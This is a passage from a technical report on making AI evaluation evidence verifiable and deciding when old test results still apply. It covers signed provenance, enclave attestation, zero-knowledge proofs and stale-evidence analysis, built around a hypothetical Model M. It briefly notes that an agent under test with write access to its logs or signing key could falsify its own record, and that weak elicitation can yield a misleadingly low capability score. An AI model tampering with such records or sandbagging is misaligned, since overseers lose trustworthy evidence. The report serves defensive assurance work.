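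*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general design for logging signed statements about products. A draft from the IETF, which develops internet standards, compares registering a statement to having it notarized, because the operator checks that the statement meets a policy before recording it. In Microsoft's version, the policy can restrict who may submit statements and in what format. Checking the submitter and the format would not establish whether M solved 18 tasks.

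A log could also expose unreported tests, but only if the developer had to register each run before starting it. Otherwise the developer could run the benchmark five times and log only the lowest score. Readers should also compare the logs they receive, in case the operator is showing them different versions.

### Recording what went in and what came out

The signed manifest lists M's weights, the harness and the transcripts, but only a provenance statement records that the weights and harness produced the transcripts. Two open specifications cover most of what is needed: in-toto, a format for signed statements about software, and SLSA, a set of rules for recording how a program was built.

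In-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a statement as one or more subjects, identified by digest, and a predicate containing what the signer asserts about them. SLSA defines a predicate for builds, with fields for the inputs, the platform and the times. An in-toto predicate for test results lists the configuration and the tests that passed or failed, but has no field for who ran them. The statement below combines the two in an invented predicate for Model M. Real statements identify types by web address and use full-length digests.

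```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement, version 1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "report-1.2.pdf", "digest": { "sha256": "9c41e07b" } },
    { "name": "transcript-list.txt", "digest": { "sha256": "c3f7915a" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "model evaluation, version 1",
  "predicate": {
    "inputs": [
      { "name": "model-m-weights.bin", "digest": { "sha256": "51d8aa36" } },
      { "name": "system-prompt.txt", "digest": { "sha256": "e7720f9d" } },
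      { "name": "settings.json", "digest": { "sha256": "08b6c4e1" } },
      { "name": "benchmark-1.0-tasks.json", "digest": { "sha256": "b3395d72" } },
      { "name": "harness.tar", "digest": { "sha256": "6af01c88" } },
      { "name": "grader.py", "digest": { "sha256": "d41b9e50" } }
    ],
    "executor": { "id": "Model M developer, evaluation service" },
    "measured": { "solved": 18, "tasks": 200, "attemptsPerTask": 1 },
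    "startedOn": "2026-05-18T09:00:00Z",
    "finishedOn": "2026-05-18T21:40:00Z"
  }
}
```

The evaluation service signs the whole statement. When a program checks the statement, it matches the subjects by digest alone, so renaming the report makes no difference. If a subject has digests from several hash functions, one match is enough. A statement that includes both SHA-256 and SHA-1 digests is therefore only as strong as SHA-1, unless the reader's software rejects SHA-1.

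The executor field deserves the most attention. Its equivalent in SLSA covers everything the reader must trust to run the build properly and record it accurately, including the hardware and the people. SLSA also requires readers to accept only particular combinations of signer and platform, so a reader should reject a record of a run on the developer's own service if it is signed with an outside laboratory's key. SLSA is designed so that experts can examine a few platforms closely and software can then check the many artifacts those platforms produce. By the same reasoning, a few well-examined evaluation services would be better than a different script in every team.

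SLSA does not protect readers from a producer who sets out to deceive them. If M's developer runs the service and holds its key, the statement is the developer's own detailed account of its work. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) points out that the party providing such records is also the party whose conduct is in question.

### Letting the processor sign

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The processor can also sign a report on the software that the enclave loaded. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the procedure, called remote attestation:

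1. The reader sends a random number, called a nonce, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
2. The processor signs the nonce together with a hash of the enclave's initial code and configuration. Its signing key traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The reader checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected value.

Engineers call this hash a *measurement*, though it is unrelated to test scores. It is useful only if the reader knows which software it was computed from. The best way to establish that is a reproducible build, where anyone can compile the published source code and get the same bytes, and therefore the same hash.

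If M's harness ran inside an enclave, it could include the digest of the weights it loaded in the signed report, and readers would no longer have to rely on the developer's word that the harness was unmodified. Sokolov tried a similar arrangement with an emulated security chip. The check detected a changed model digest, a replayed old report, and an altered outcome. A test on an emulated chip can show that the procedure works, but not that real hardware would withstand an attack.

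### A Llama model in an enclave

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a developer and an auditor to run a test without showing each other the weights or the questions. Both check the enclave's report and then send the enclave their encrypted material. The enclave runs the test and releases a signed report containing digests of the model, the test code and the data. The only test result in this signed report is the overall score. The signed report goes into a public log.

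After the audit, customers can use the model in another enclave, which confirms with each answer that it has loaded the audited weights. Few other mechanisms connect an old test result to the system in use today.

The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, without a GPU. The researchers rounded the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 4 bits to save memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge (MMLU), summarising, and toxic conversations.

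| | Enclave | Ordinary CPU, same number of cores | GPU, weights not rounded to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary CPU, which in turn cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, and most of the extra cost came from working without a GPU.

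The lower accuracy is a bigger problem for an assurance case. An enclave can prove that the rounded model came from the original, but not that the two would score the same. In a test for hazardous capabilities, the rounded model could fall below a threshold that the original exceeds.

GPUs with their own enclave mode largely remove the need for rounding. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues noted that this mode didn't work across several GPUs, so it couldn't be used for the largest models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer systems that also encrypt the links between GPUs.

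Estimates of the slowdown vary. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports delays about 21% longer for one model and 27–30% longer for another. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a slowdown of less than 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one. Even a 30% slowdown would matter little for an occasional safety test.

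### Gemini and the secret prompts

Trask, Messing and colleagues reported in *Double Blind Evals* (November 2026) that they had used a GPU enclave to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model. They ran it on one NVIDIA H100 in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor protecting the rest of the machine. AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards from the AILuminate benchmark's reserve set, which no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts. An earlier trial in 2024 used only the old GPT-2 model and five rows of data.

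Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the method and not about Gemini's safety. Their figure for the slowdown, less than 5%, comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from the pilot. AVERI's staff graded the outputs themselves, so readers can't use the hardware report to check the grading.

There were also gaps in what outsiders could check:

- Some of Google's code was proprietary and closed to inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted.
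- Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because each build uses a private signing key.
- Google's own services sign and verify the attestation report.

Enclaves are persuasive when the cloud provider and the chip maker have no reason to collude against the user. In this pilot, Google was the cloud provider and also owned the model under test. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this required extra trust in Google and plan to revisit it. Even so, AVERI's prompts were better protected than if AVERI had sent them to Google's API in readable form. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle now is the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

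Every enclave also depends on its manufacturer, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from different manufacturers, so that each reader can choose which one to trust. But a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then leak the weights or the questions.

### Replacing the chip maker with a proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. For an evaluation, the developer publishes a digest of the weights, then proves for each question that weights with this digest produce the stated answer. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this on several small models in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. For a language model with only 250,000 parameters, one proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes)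 to produce and less than three seconds to check.

Proofs have since become far cheaper. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token for a model with about 32 billion parameters:

32 × 10⁹ × (0.48 to 0.75) × 10⁻¹² seconds ≈ 15 to 24 milliseconds per token

If M were that size and its 200 transcripts averaged 50,000 tokens, proving the whole run would take one GPU roughly two to three days, or longer if long transcripts needed more compute per token. *Sable* doesn't yet hide the weights. A rival system, FlashProve, does so with similar compute per active parameter, but only at a context of 1,024 tokens.

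Proving time still depends heavily on the method and hardware. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds to prove 16 tokens of the smallest GPT-2 model on ordinary processors. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method that proves only a sample of the calculation. This method takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with an older system, but the proof is much larger and gives weaker assurance.

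These proofs cover only the model's own calculations. In an agent test, the tools, time limit and grader can also affect the score, and somebody would have to verify those separately.

### Evidence bundles

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes that regulators license each use of a high-risk AI system, based on a fixed bundle of evidence. The bundle identifies every report, log and declaration by its digest and has a digest of its own. An "audit package" adds the policy version, the scores and the decision. The authority signs a certificate containing the package's digest and an expiry date, and can later revoke the certificate. Years afterwards, a court could establish exactly what evidence the authority had seen.

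Saparning describes no implementation, pilot or user, only a plan for insurers to adopt the scheme in 2026–2027 and regulators from 2027. A digest mismatch would expose an audit that was altered after submission, but an audit that was fake from the start would still match its digest. Saparning therefore overstates what digests can do when he argues that a mismatch would expose fake audits.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) describes working software, *NovaFabric*, that uses a signature, a timestamp and a public log to seal records of what AI agents did. The software detected all three kinds of tampering that he tried. But by his measure the records were only about 65% complete, because the software doesn't yet capture some kinds of event. A valid seal therefore shows that nobody has altered a record since it was sealed, but doesn't show whether anything is missing from it.

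### False records with valid signatures

Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can seal a false record and that no later check will detect it. The best protection is to divide the work among several parties. If an outside laboratory runs M's test and signs the record with its own key, and the reviewer supplies the random number, the developer would have to deceive the laboratory or win its cooperation to get a false record sealed. A reviewer who has the transcripts can also rescore them.

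Someone who steals the developer's signing key can sign as the developer. The developer can revoke the key after discovering the theft, but readers will then doubt everything signed with that key, including the genuine reports. A timestamp or log entry from before the theft removes this doubt about the older records, so timestamps are useful even when the exact date doesn't matter.

An honest laboratory using a flawless enclave would still have signed the mistaken score of 18 from M's faulty grader. The provenance statement would at least let a reader later trace the results that depended on grader d41b9e50.

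If an agent under test can write to its own logs or access the signing key, it can falsify the record before anyone signs it.

### Signatures that must last for decades

Most signatures today use RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. A powerful enough quantum computer could work out any such signer's private key from the public one. A forger in 2045 could then sign a false report with the key that M's developer used in 2026. The digests are much safer, since the best known quantum attack would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a substitute for a given file.

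On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant algorithms. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, it told them to list every use of digital signatures and to prioritise firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, which may be impossible to update later. In a joint statement that day, the NSA and two other US bodies said recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat to current cryptography. The NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, wants organisations with valuable data or critical systems to complete their most urgent changes by 1 January 2031.

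None of this advice mentions assurance cases, but it fairly clearly implies that new evidence should carry a quantum-resistant signature. NIST has standardised two kinds, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, and said on 3 December that it remained confident in them, according to Fakti.bg's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption*.

ML-DSA depends on the mathematics of lattices. Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on that mathematics three days earlier, but experts say it falls far short of breaking the standard. SLH-DSA depends only on hash functions, so a cautious developer could sign long-lived records with both schemes. Schemes that NIST is still considering are a poor choice. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that in July an Anthropic model recovered working keys for a small version of one of them, HAWK.

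The developer should have M's signed manifest timestamped again under a quantum-resistant algorithm before anyone can break the original signature algorithm. Readers in 2045 will then know that the signature dates from a time when forging it was infeasible. To check the signature, they will also need the original public key and certificates, so the developer should store those with the manifest.

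Enclave reports are harder to protect because the signing key is usually an elliptic-curve key built into the chip. The developer can't make a 2026 chip sign with an algorithm it doesn't support, but can timestamp the chip's reports in the same way.

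## When the system changes, which evidence still applies?

A signed manifest records what the developer of Model M tested in May. By July the developer may have retrained M, given it a web browser or reworded its system prompt. Repeating every test after every change would be slow and expensive, so developers reuse the results they think a change has not affected. Working out which results still apply is called *change-impact analysis*. Engineers have traditionally done it by hand, checking whether each item in the case still describes the system.

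### Version numbers for a fuel gauge

Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, proposed storing enough information in a GSN diagram for a program to do part of this work. Wherever a goal or context node mentions a design document, the author adds the document's version number. Each solution gets a version number too, along with an *input manifest*, which lists everything that went into producing the evidence:

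m = {(a₁, v₁), …, (aₙ, vₙ)}

Each a is an artifact and each v is its version. A program can then make three checks:

- It can find two versions of the same evidence cited in one argument.
- It can find out-of-date evidence, by looking for a manifest that lists an older version of an artifact than the one cited elsewhere in the case.
- It can start from an artifact that has changed and find every manifest that lists the old version.

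Their example is a system that monitors the fuel level in heavy road vehicles, where the engine powers the steering and brakes, so running out of fuel can cause an accident. The software's five threads take turns on one processor, and engineers had used a model checker to show that the threads could not get stuck. Suppose an engineer moves the fuel-estimation tasks into the thread that issues warnings, deletes the old thread, and records the new design as version 1.1. The manifest for the model-checking result still lists an earlier version, so the program that checks the manifests flags that result as suspect. It also flags a claim about the design that may refer to the deleted thread.

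An item's inputs can have inputs too. A fault-tree analysis works out how component failures could combine into an accident. It may use an earlier analysis of failure modes, which uses the results of life tests on a component. If each item lists its direct inputs, the program can compute the *closure*, the full set of direct and indirect inputs. It would then flag the fault tree when there are new life-test results, even though the fault tree's manifest doesn't list them.

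Jaradat and colleagues had not built or tried any of this. They acknowledged that the basic idea was old, since programmers already used a tool called `make` to rebuild whatever was out of date. The checks depend on somebody recording the new version number. If the engineer had changed the fuel system's design without updating the number, the program would have flagged nothing.

### Six conditions for reusing a result

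Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, set out when an old result can replace a new test, and measured how often real projects would get this wrong. They call each required check, such as a fairness test or a security scan, a *control*. A written policy states which controls are mandatory at each level of risk. For each control, it lists the inputs, the maximum age of a result and who may sign it.

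A stored record is valid for a new release if it meets six conditions:

1. Someone whom the policy authorises for this control signed it, and the signature is genuine.
2. The policy's rules for this control are the same as when the control ran.
3. The release has the same intended use, deployment setting and risk level.
4. The record lists exactly the inputs that the policy declares, and the digest of each matches the release.
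5. The record is not too old.
6. The result was a pass.

The fourth condition is an input manifest with digests in place of version numbers, so nobody has to remember to update a number.

Reusing valid records leads to the same release decision as running every control again, provided that:

- each declaration is complete, meaning it includes every input that could change the control's result
- every declared input has a digest, or there is an explicit rule for treating two versions as equivalent
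- each control always gives the same result for the same inputs, or both approaches apply the same statistical rule
- the release gate, the program that approves or blocks a release, enforces the six conditions for every mandatory control.

Controls without a valid record have to run under either approach. For the others, matching digests show that the declared inputs are unchanged. If the declaration is complete, nothing else could affect the result, so a new run would give the same answer.

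If the declaration omits an input, that input can change without affecting any of the six conditions. The record then remains valid under the policy, even though the system it describes testing has since changed.

Language models have difficulty meeting the requirement for consistent results. *Chronicle* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, notes that rerunning an agent rarely reproduces the same steps, partly because its tools read data that has since changed. Applying the same statistical rule to both runs doesn't fully solve this. If M had an 18% chance of solving each of its 200 tasks, it would solve 36 on average, but about a quarter of runs would reach the threshold of 40. Reusing an old pass and rerunning the test could therefore lead to different decisions by chance alone.

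### Nine faults and three gates

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a gate that enforces the six conditions and tested it on nine faults and manipulations. They compared it with two weaker designs. One accepts the planner's choice of which controls to rerun and approves the release if those controls all pass. The other requires a signed pass for every mandatory control but doesn't check who signed it or which version of the system it describes.

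| What went wrong | Gate that trusts the planner | Gate that checks only signatures | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner skipped a control that needed to run again | Released | Released | Stopped |
| The evidence came from a different deployment | Released | Released | Stopped |
| Somebody changed a fail to a pass after signing | Released | Stopped | Stopped |
| The model team signed its own test | Released | Released | Stopped |
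| The evidence had expired | Stopped | Released | Stopped |
| The policy changed before release | Released | Stopped | Stopped |
| The team claimed a lower risk level | Released | Released | Stopped |
| A mandatory control never ran | Released | Stopped | Stopped |
| An undeclared input changed | Released | Released | Released |
| **Stopped** | **1 of 9** | **3 of 9** | **8 of 9** |

In the last scenario, somebody changed the definition of the groups that a fairness test compared, and the policy didn't list that definition as an input. The same people designed the gate and the scenarios, so eight out of nine is not an estimate of how well the gate would do against real attackers. The result does show that careful checking of records can't make up for an incomplete list of inputs. Checking each record takes only about 42 microseconds.

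### 714 pipelines, replayed

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla studied how often declarations are incomplete in projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), an open-source tool for machine-learning work. A DVC project divides its work into stages, such as preparing data, training a model and evaluating it. A configuration file lists each stage's command, inputs and outputs. DVC reruns a stage only if its definition or a declared input or setting has changed, so, like the gate, it relies on the declarations.

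They replayed 38,083 commits from 714 public projects, treating each stage as a control. For each commit, they worked out which stages DVC would rerun and which had actually changed. To find the stages that had changed, a program read each stage's code, followed its imports (the other code files it loads) and noted any configuration files the code named. It ignored edits to comments and formatting.

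DVC's rule avoided 83.4% of stage executions. But in 3.3% of commits (95% interval 2.4–4.5%), it would have reused at least one stage whose code or configuration had changed. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla call this stale reuse, and it occurred in 218 of the projects (31%). Incomplete declarations were much more common. Of the stages that ran Python code, 54% left at least one of the project's own code files undeclared, but an undeclared file rarely changes unless a declared one does too.

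Evaluation stages were stale most often, at about 4.9% of those reused, compared with 2.8% for training and 2.0% for data preparation. This is worrying because evaluation stages produce the figures that an assurance case would cite. But stages that formally record metrics or plots were stale in only 0.9% of commits.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla then examined 40 randomly chosen cases by hand. In 36, the stage depended on something undeclared. In 14 of those, the change had plausibly altered the output, including one that rewrote a system prompt for AI agents in a benchmark. The other 22 changes were harmless, such as a new constant that nothing used. The analysis program was wrong in the remaining four cases. Multiplying the 3.3% by 14/40 suggests that about 1.2% of all commits would have kept a result that was probably wrong.

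Most of the problem has an inexpensive solution, which is to have a program add the imported code to each declaration.

| Rule for running stages again | Stages run | Commits with stale code or configuration | The same, counting changes to installed software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Declared inputs | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Declared inputs and imported code | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
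| Declared inputs, imported code and installed software | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Declared inputs, but run everything if an undeclared file changes | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Adding imported code removes most of the stale reuse but increases the work by 1.8 percentage points. Installed software is harder to handle because a package update could affect every stage or none, and a program can't determine which from the code alone.

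These figures come from public projects, many of them personal or for university courses, and companies may declare their inputs more carefully or less. Most commits are not releases. The analysis program also misses data kept outside a project and files whose names the code computes at run time, so the true rate of stale reuse is probably higher than 3.3%.

There is little direct evidence of how often stale reuse changes a result. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tried to run the affected stages before and after the change for 40 events. Only three gave a usable comparison, and most of the others failed because of missing files, missing packages or errors in the code. The output changed in one of the three, from a project that predicts which customers will leave a company. Somebody had added 13 features to a configuration file that was not declared to DVC, so DVC would have kept the old training table.

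### House values in Cook County

One of the 714 projects is the software that the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois uses to produce initial values for homes. Its evaluation stage reports how consistent the valuations are and whether they treat cheap and expensive homes alike. Until August 2024, the project declared its data and settings but not the scripts it ran.

On 24 January 2024 a programmer replaced `pmin`, which takes the smaller of two numbers, with `pmax`, which takes the larger, in the evaluation script. The old line had capped every estimated value at 1 before the script calculated its statistics. The new line raised every value below 1 to 1. Because the script wasn't a declared input, DVC would have kept the old statistics, and a gate that checked declared inputs would have accepted them.

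The replay found stale reuse in 83 of the 264 commits (31%) before August 2024. That month the maintainers added each stage's script to its declared inputs, and the replay found no stale reuse in the next 141 commits. The replay can't show whether the office ever relied on an out-of-date figure, because staff could have told DVC to run every stage. But the maintainers' correction is good evidence that the analysis found a real gap.

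### Model M with a new system prompt

Suppose M's developer uses a gate like this one. The policy for the 200-task test declares the weights, settings, task file, harness and grader, but accidentally omits the system prompt. In July the developer rewrites the prompt to tell M to check its work and try another approach when it gets stuck.

As a safeguard, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's planner runs every control if a changed file doesn't appear in any declaration. But if the policy lists the prompt only as an input to a privacy test, the safeguard doesn't apply, and the planner reruns only that test. When the gate checks the old record of the 200-task test, the signature is genuine, the rules and context are the same, all five digests match, and the record is a recent pass. The gate therefore approves the release based on the old result of 18 solved tasks, although M might solve 41 with the new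 prompt.

If the policy had listed `system-prompt.txt`, its digest would no longer have matched, and the gate would have required a new run. Automatic analysis of the code might still have missed the file. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's program looks for configuration files in four formats, and plain text isn't one of them. The developer could more reliably build the declaration from a log of every file the harness opens during a test. Neither method would help if M ran at an outside provider that changed the prompt without telling anyone.

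The developer could also run a random sample of the reused tests again. If the chance of choosing any one test is r, the chance that an undeclared dependency escapes this check in all of n releases is:

(1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 0.1 and n = 10, the chance of escape is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. It would take 29 releases to fall below 5%. The formula also assumes that a new run always reveals the problem. If only 35% of stale results differ on a new run, as the 14 cases in 40 suggest, the chance of escape over ten releases rises to about 70%.

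In the replay, rerunning a random 10% of reused stages and declaring each missing input when it was found reduced the number of commits with stale reuse by 22% at best. Declaring imported code from the start reduced it by 87%. Random checks are therefore better for discovering that declarations are incomplete than for repairing them one at a time.

### How big is a small change?

Even with a complete declaration, somebody has to decide whether a change is large enough to matter. *R-BED* has a table for making this decision, based on the size of the change and how much the evidence depends on the component.

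| Dependence on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still applies. Evidence marked "retest" can support an existing approval until a deadline, but not a new decision. If a record declares no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest. The table is a suggested default that nobody has tested, and it doesn't cover the combined effect of many small changes.

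It is also hard to define a patch for a language model. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 refused a benchmark request but not all related wordings of it. The experiment varied the user's request, not the system prompt, but rewording a system prompt could plausibly have similar effects, so a short edit can change the system's behavior substantially.

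*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) sets a much stricter standard. A change counts as unable to affect any decision only if there is a proof that every path to a decision runs identical code on identical inputs. A new report layout could meet this standard, but an edit to the system prompt never could, because the prompt is an input.

The type of change doesn't reliably indicate which evidence still applies either. In a small trial of text classifiers, *Alteron* (2026) flagged 16 cases of worse behaviour over three successive updates, and only one came from quantization. Yet in Schnabl and colleagues' enclave experiment, the quantized Llama model scored noticeably lower on general knowledge than the original.

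European rules use broader categories. Under the EU AI Act, changing the intended purpose of a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" that requires a new conformity assessment, as *Update Opacity* (2026) explains. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose models, agree to update their safety report if a model's capabilities change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer. If the change is deliberate, they must finish the update before releasing the changed model. However, a developer may have to run the tests to learn whether the change was material enough to require them.

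A small comparison can help to break this circle. *RADE* (2026) suggests giving the old and new versions the same requests and measuring how often the outcome differs:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request and g is the type of outcome, such as an answer or a refusal. For M, the outcome could be whether it solved the task. If, after a change, M solved ten tasks it used to fail but failed ten it used to solve, its score would still be 18, but D would be 20 out of 200, or 10%. The developer should first compare the old version with itself to see how much of this difference is due to chance. D also doesn't count changes in an answer's content that leave the type of outcome the same, such as a correct answer becoming a wrong one.

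A difference on one task may mean little, and an overall score may hide a serious problem in one area. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups similar tests on which the system mostly succeeds or mostly fails. After a change, it runs a few tests from each group and uses the logs to predict which groups have got worse. On software-repair tasks, this found the affected groups sooner than testing in random order. The ranking is a good way to decide what to test first, but a low-ranked group may still have changed.

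### Borrowing evidence from another model

Developers also reuse evidence across models. In its model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google DeepMind (2026) states that earlier risk analysis for Gemini Robotics 1.5 "remain[s] relevant". Anthropic judged in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model posed no more chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5, and gave Opus 5 the same protections as Opus 4.8.

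The Code of Practice has rules for such comparisons. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk if it meets three criteria:

- The company doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
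- No known difference between the models is likely to increase the risk materially.

The reference model must either have gone through a full assessment or have been on the market before the code came out, and the company must know enough about how it works. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped, which is a long time for its safety case to depend on evidence the company no longer accepts.

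Closely related models can behave differently. In 2025 a Google spokesperson said the company would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". A critic quoted by Fortune objected that this might leave out versions trained further for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original.

### Run everything again, or choose?

The main argument for rerunning everything is that it doesn't depend on anyone having listed the inputs correctly. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a smaller version, in which a fixed set of important tests runs automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates or the method for ranking retrieved documents changes, or the document collection has a major update. The developer then compares the results with earlier ones to check for new factual errors or weaker refusals.

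But much of the evidence in an assurance case can't be regenerated automatically. An external review like the one by Barrett and colleagues takes months, too long to repeat after every prompt edit. Repeating everything might also delay an urgent safety fix. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case state in advance which events require a new assessment, including model updates, unexpected jumps in capability and wider deployment.

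Selective reuse can save a lot of work, although the DVC figures count stages, so they don't show how many hours or how much money it saves. Selective reuse also requires the developer to know how items of evidence combine. *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (Goswami, 2026) presents a method for finding the cheapest set of old evidence that still supports every property a software change must preserve. In one example, a system is safe only if it both detects invalid actions and has a mechanism that blocks them. A simplified method that treated evidence of either one as sufficient chose inadequate evidence in 135 of 267 artificial test cases. Those failures follow from how the simplified method works, so they don't show how often engineers make this mistake. Goswami also takes the list of properties to preserve as given, and an incomplete list would cause the same problem as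 an incomplete declaration.

Replaying a recorded run can partly test a change without rerunning every step. *Chronicle* runs new code for selected steps of an agent's work and takes the results of the other steps from a recording. On six recorded failures, replaying the full recording gave identical results 20 times out of 20. The method works well for checking whether a fix prevents a known failure, but it would be a poor way to measure M's score with a new prompt, because M might take steps that the recording doesn't contain.

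The developer of Model M should rerun the 200-task test after any change to the weights, prompt, tools, settings, harness or grader, however small it looks. The test runs automatically in less than a day, and a wrong result could put a hazardous model on the market without safeguards. Selective reuse makes more sense for expert red-teaming and outside reviews. After each change, a named person should decide whether the old findings still apply and record the reason.

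## Does an unaltered artifact support the claim it is cited for?

Suppose the developer of Model M has rerun the 200-task test on the current system and pinned every file. A reviewer recomputes the digests, and they all match. The reviewer now knows that the files are identical to the ones the developer cited. Matching digests don't show whether the files support a claim, which depends on their contents, the claim, and the context in which people will rely on it.

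If a developer cites the same file for a broader claim, the support becomes weaker even though the file hasn't changed. A report that a model solved 18 of 200 tasks is strong evidence that the grader passed 18 answers. It is weaker evidence that the model is below a 20% threshold, and weaker still that the model couldn't help anyone with a dangerous project. The report's digest is the same whichever claim the developer cites it for.

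### From a score to a claim about danger

The assurance literature breaks this inference into steps. *Elaborating the Concept of Evidence in Safety Cases* (Sun and Kelly, 2012) starts from "evidence assertions", the most basic statements an author can draw from the source data. For M, one would be "the report gives a score of 18 out of 200". Sun's doctoral thesis, *Establishing Confidence in Safety Assessment Evidence* (2012), adds that a safety case should argue separately that an assessment is good enough to serve as evidence.

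*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides the use of evidence into two claims. The first is about "something measured" and describes what the evidence is, such as "we ran these tests, with these results". The second is about "something useful" and describes what the evidence means. Moving from the first claim to the second requires a theory that explains why the second follows from the first, and a written justification.

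In the Second World War, the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes, and had counted the bullet holes in those returning from combat. Among the parts it listed, the fuselage had the most, at 1.73 per square foot, and the engine the fewest, at 1.11. The count covered only planes that had survived, so it showed where a plane could take damage and still get home. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended putting the armour where there were no holes. The table of bullet holes was accurate, and a matching digest would have shown that it was unaltered, but it didn't support armouring the fuselage.

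For Model M, the inference has at least five steps.

| Statement | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The report gives a score of 18 out of 200 | The reader misses a note that excludes some tasks |
| M solved 18 of the 200 tasks in this set-up | The grader fails correct answers or skips some attempts |
| M could not have solved 40 with more help | The testers used a poor prompt, or allowed too little time or too few attempts |
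| The system on sale could not solve 40 either | Customers get a browser or a different system prompt |
| M is not capable enough to be dangerous | The tasks are a poor stand-in for the danger, or 20% is the wrong limit |

The third step concerns *elicitation*, the effort testers put into bringing out everything a model can do. It deserves particular suspicion in a case like this one, because the developer wants a low score and weak elicitation can produce one.

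*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives an AI example of the fourth step, applying Assurance 2.0 to a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One of the case's claims is that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day. Evidence that the monitoring can detect attacks doesn't show that it detects them within a day. If that doubt is large enough and nobody can resolve it, the whole case fails.

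### How much is 18 out of 200 worth?

Bloomfield and Rushby want evidence to distinguish a claim from its opposite. They measure this with a formula that Good and Turing used in wartime code-breaking:

Good(C, E) = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C) ]

C is the claim and E is the evidence. P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E | ¬C) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Irrelevant evidence gets a value of 0.

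Let C be "M can't solve 20% of the tasks, even with good elicitation", and let E be a test score below 20%. Suppose there is a 95% chance of a low score if C is true. If the testers tried hard, a more capable model might have only a 5% chance of scoring so low. The ratio is then 19, and its base-10 logarithm is 1.28. If they made one lazy attempt at each task, a more capable model might score low 60% of the time, and the measure falls to 0.20. A reviewer who began at 50% confidence would end at 95% in the first case and 61% in the second. (These probabilities are invented.)

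The same mathematics shows why repeating a test adds little. If E₁ is the first piece of evidence and E₂ the second:

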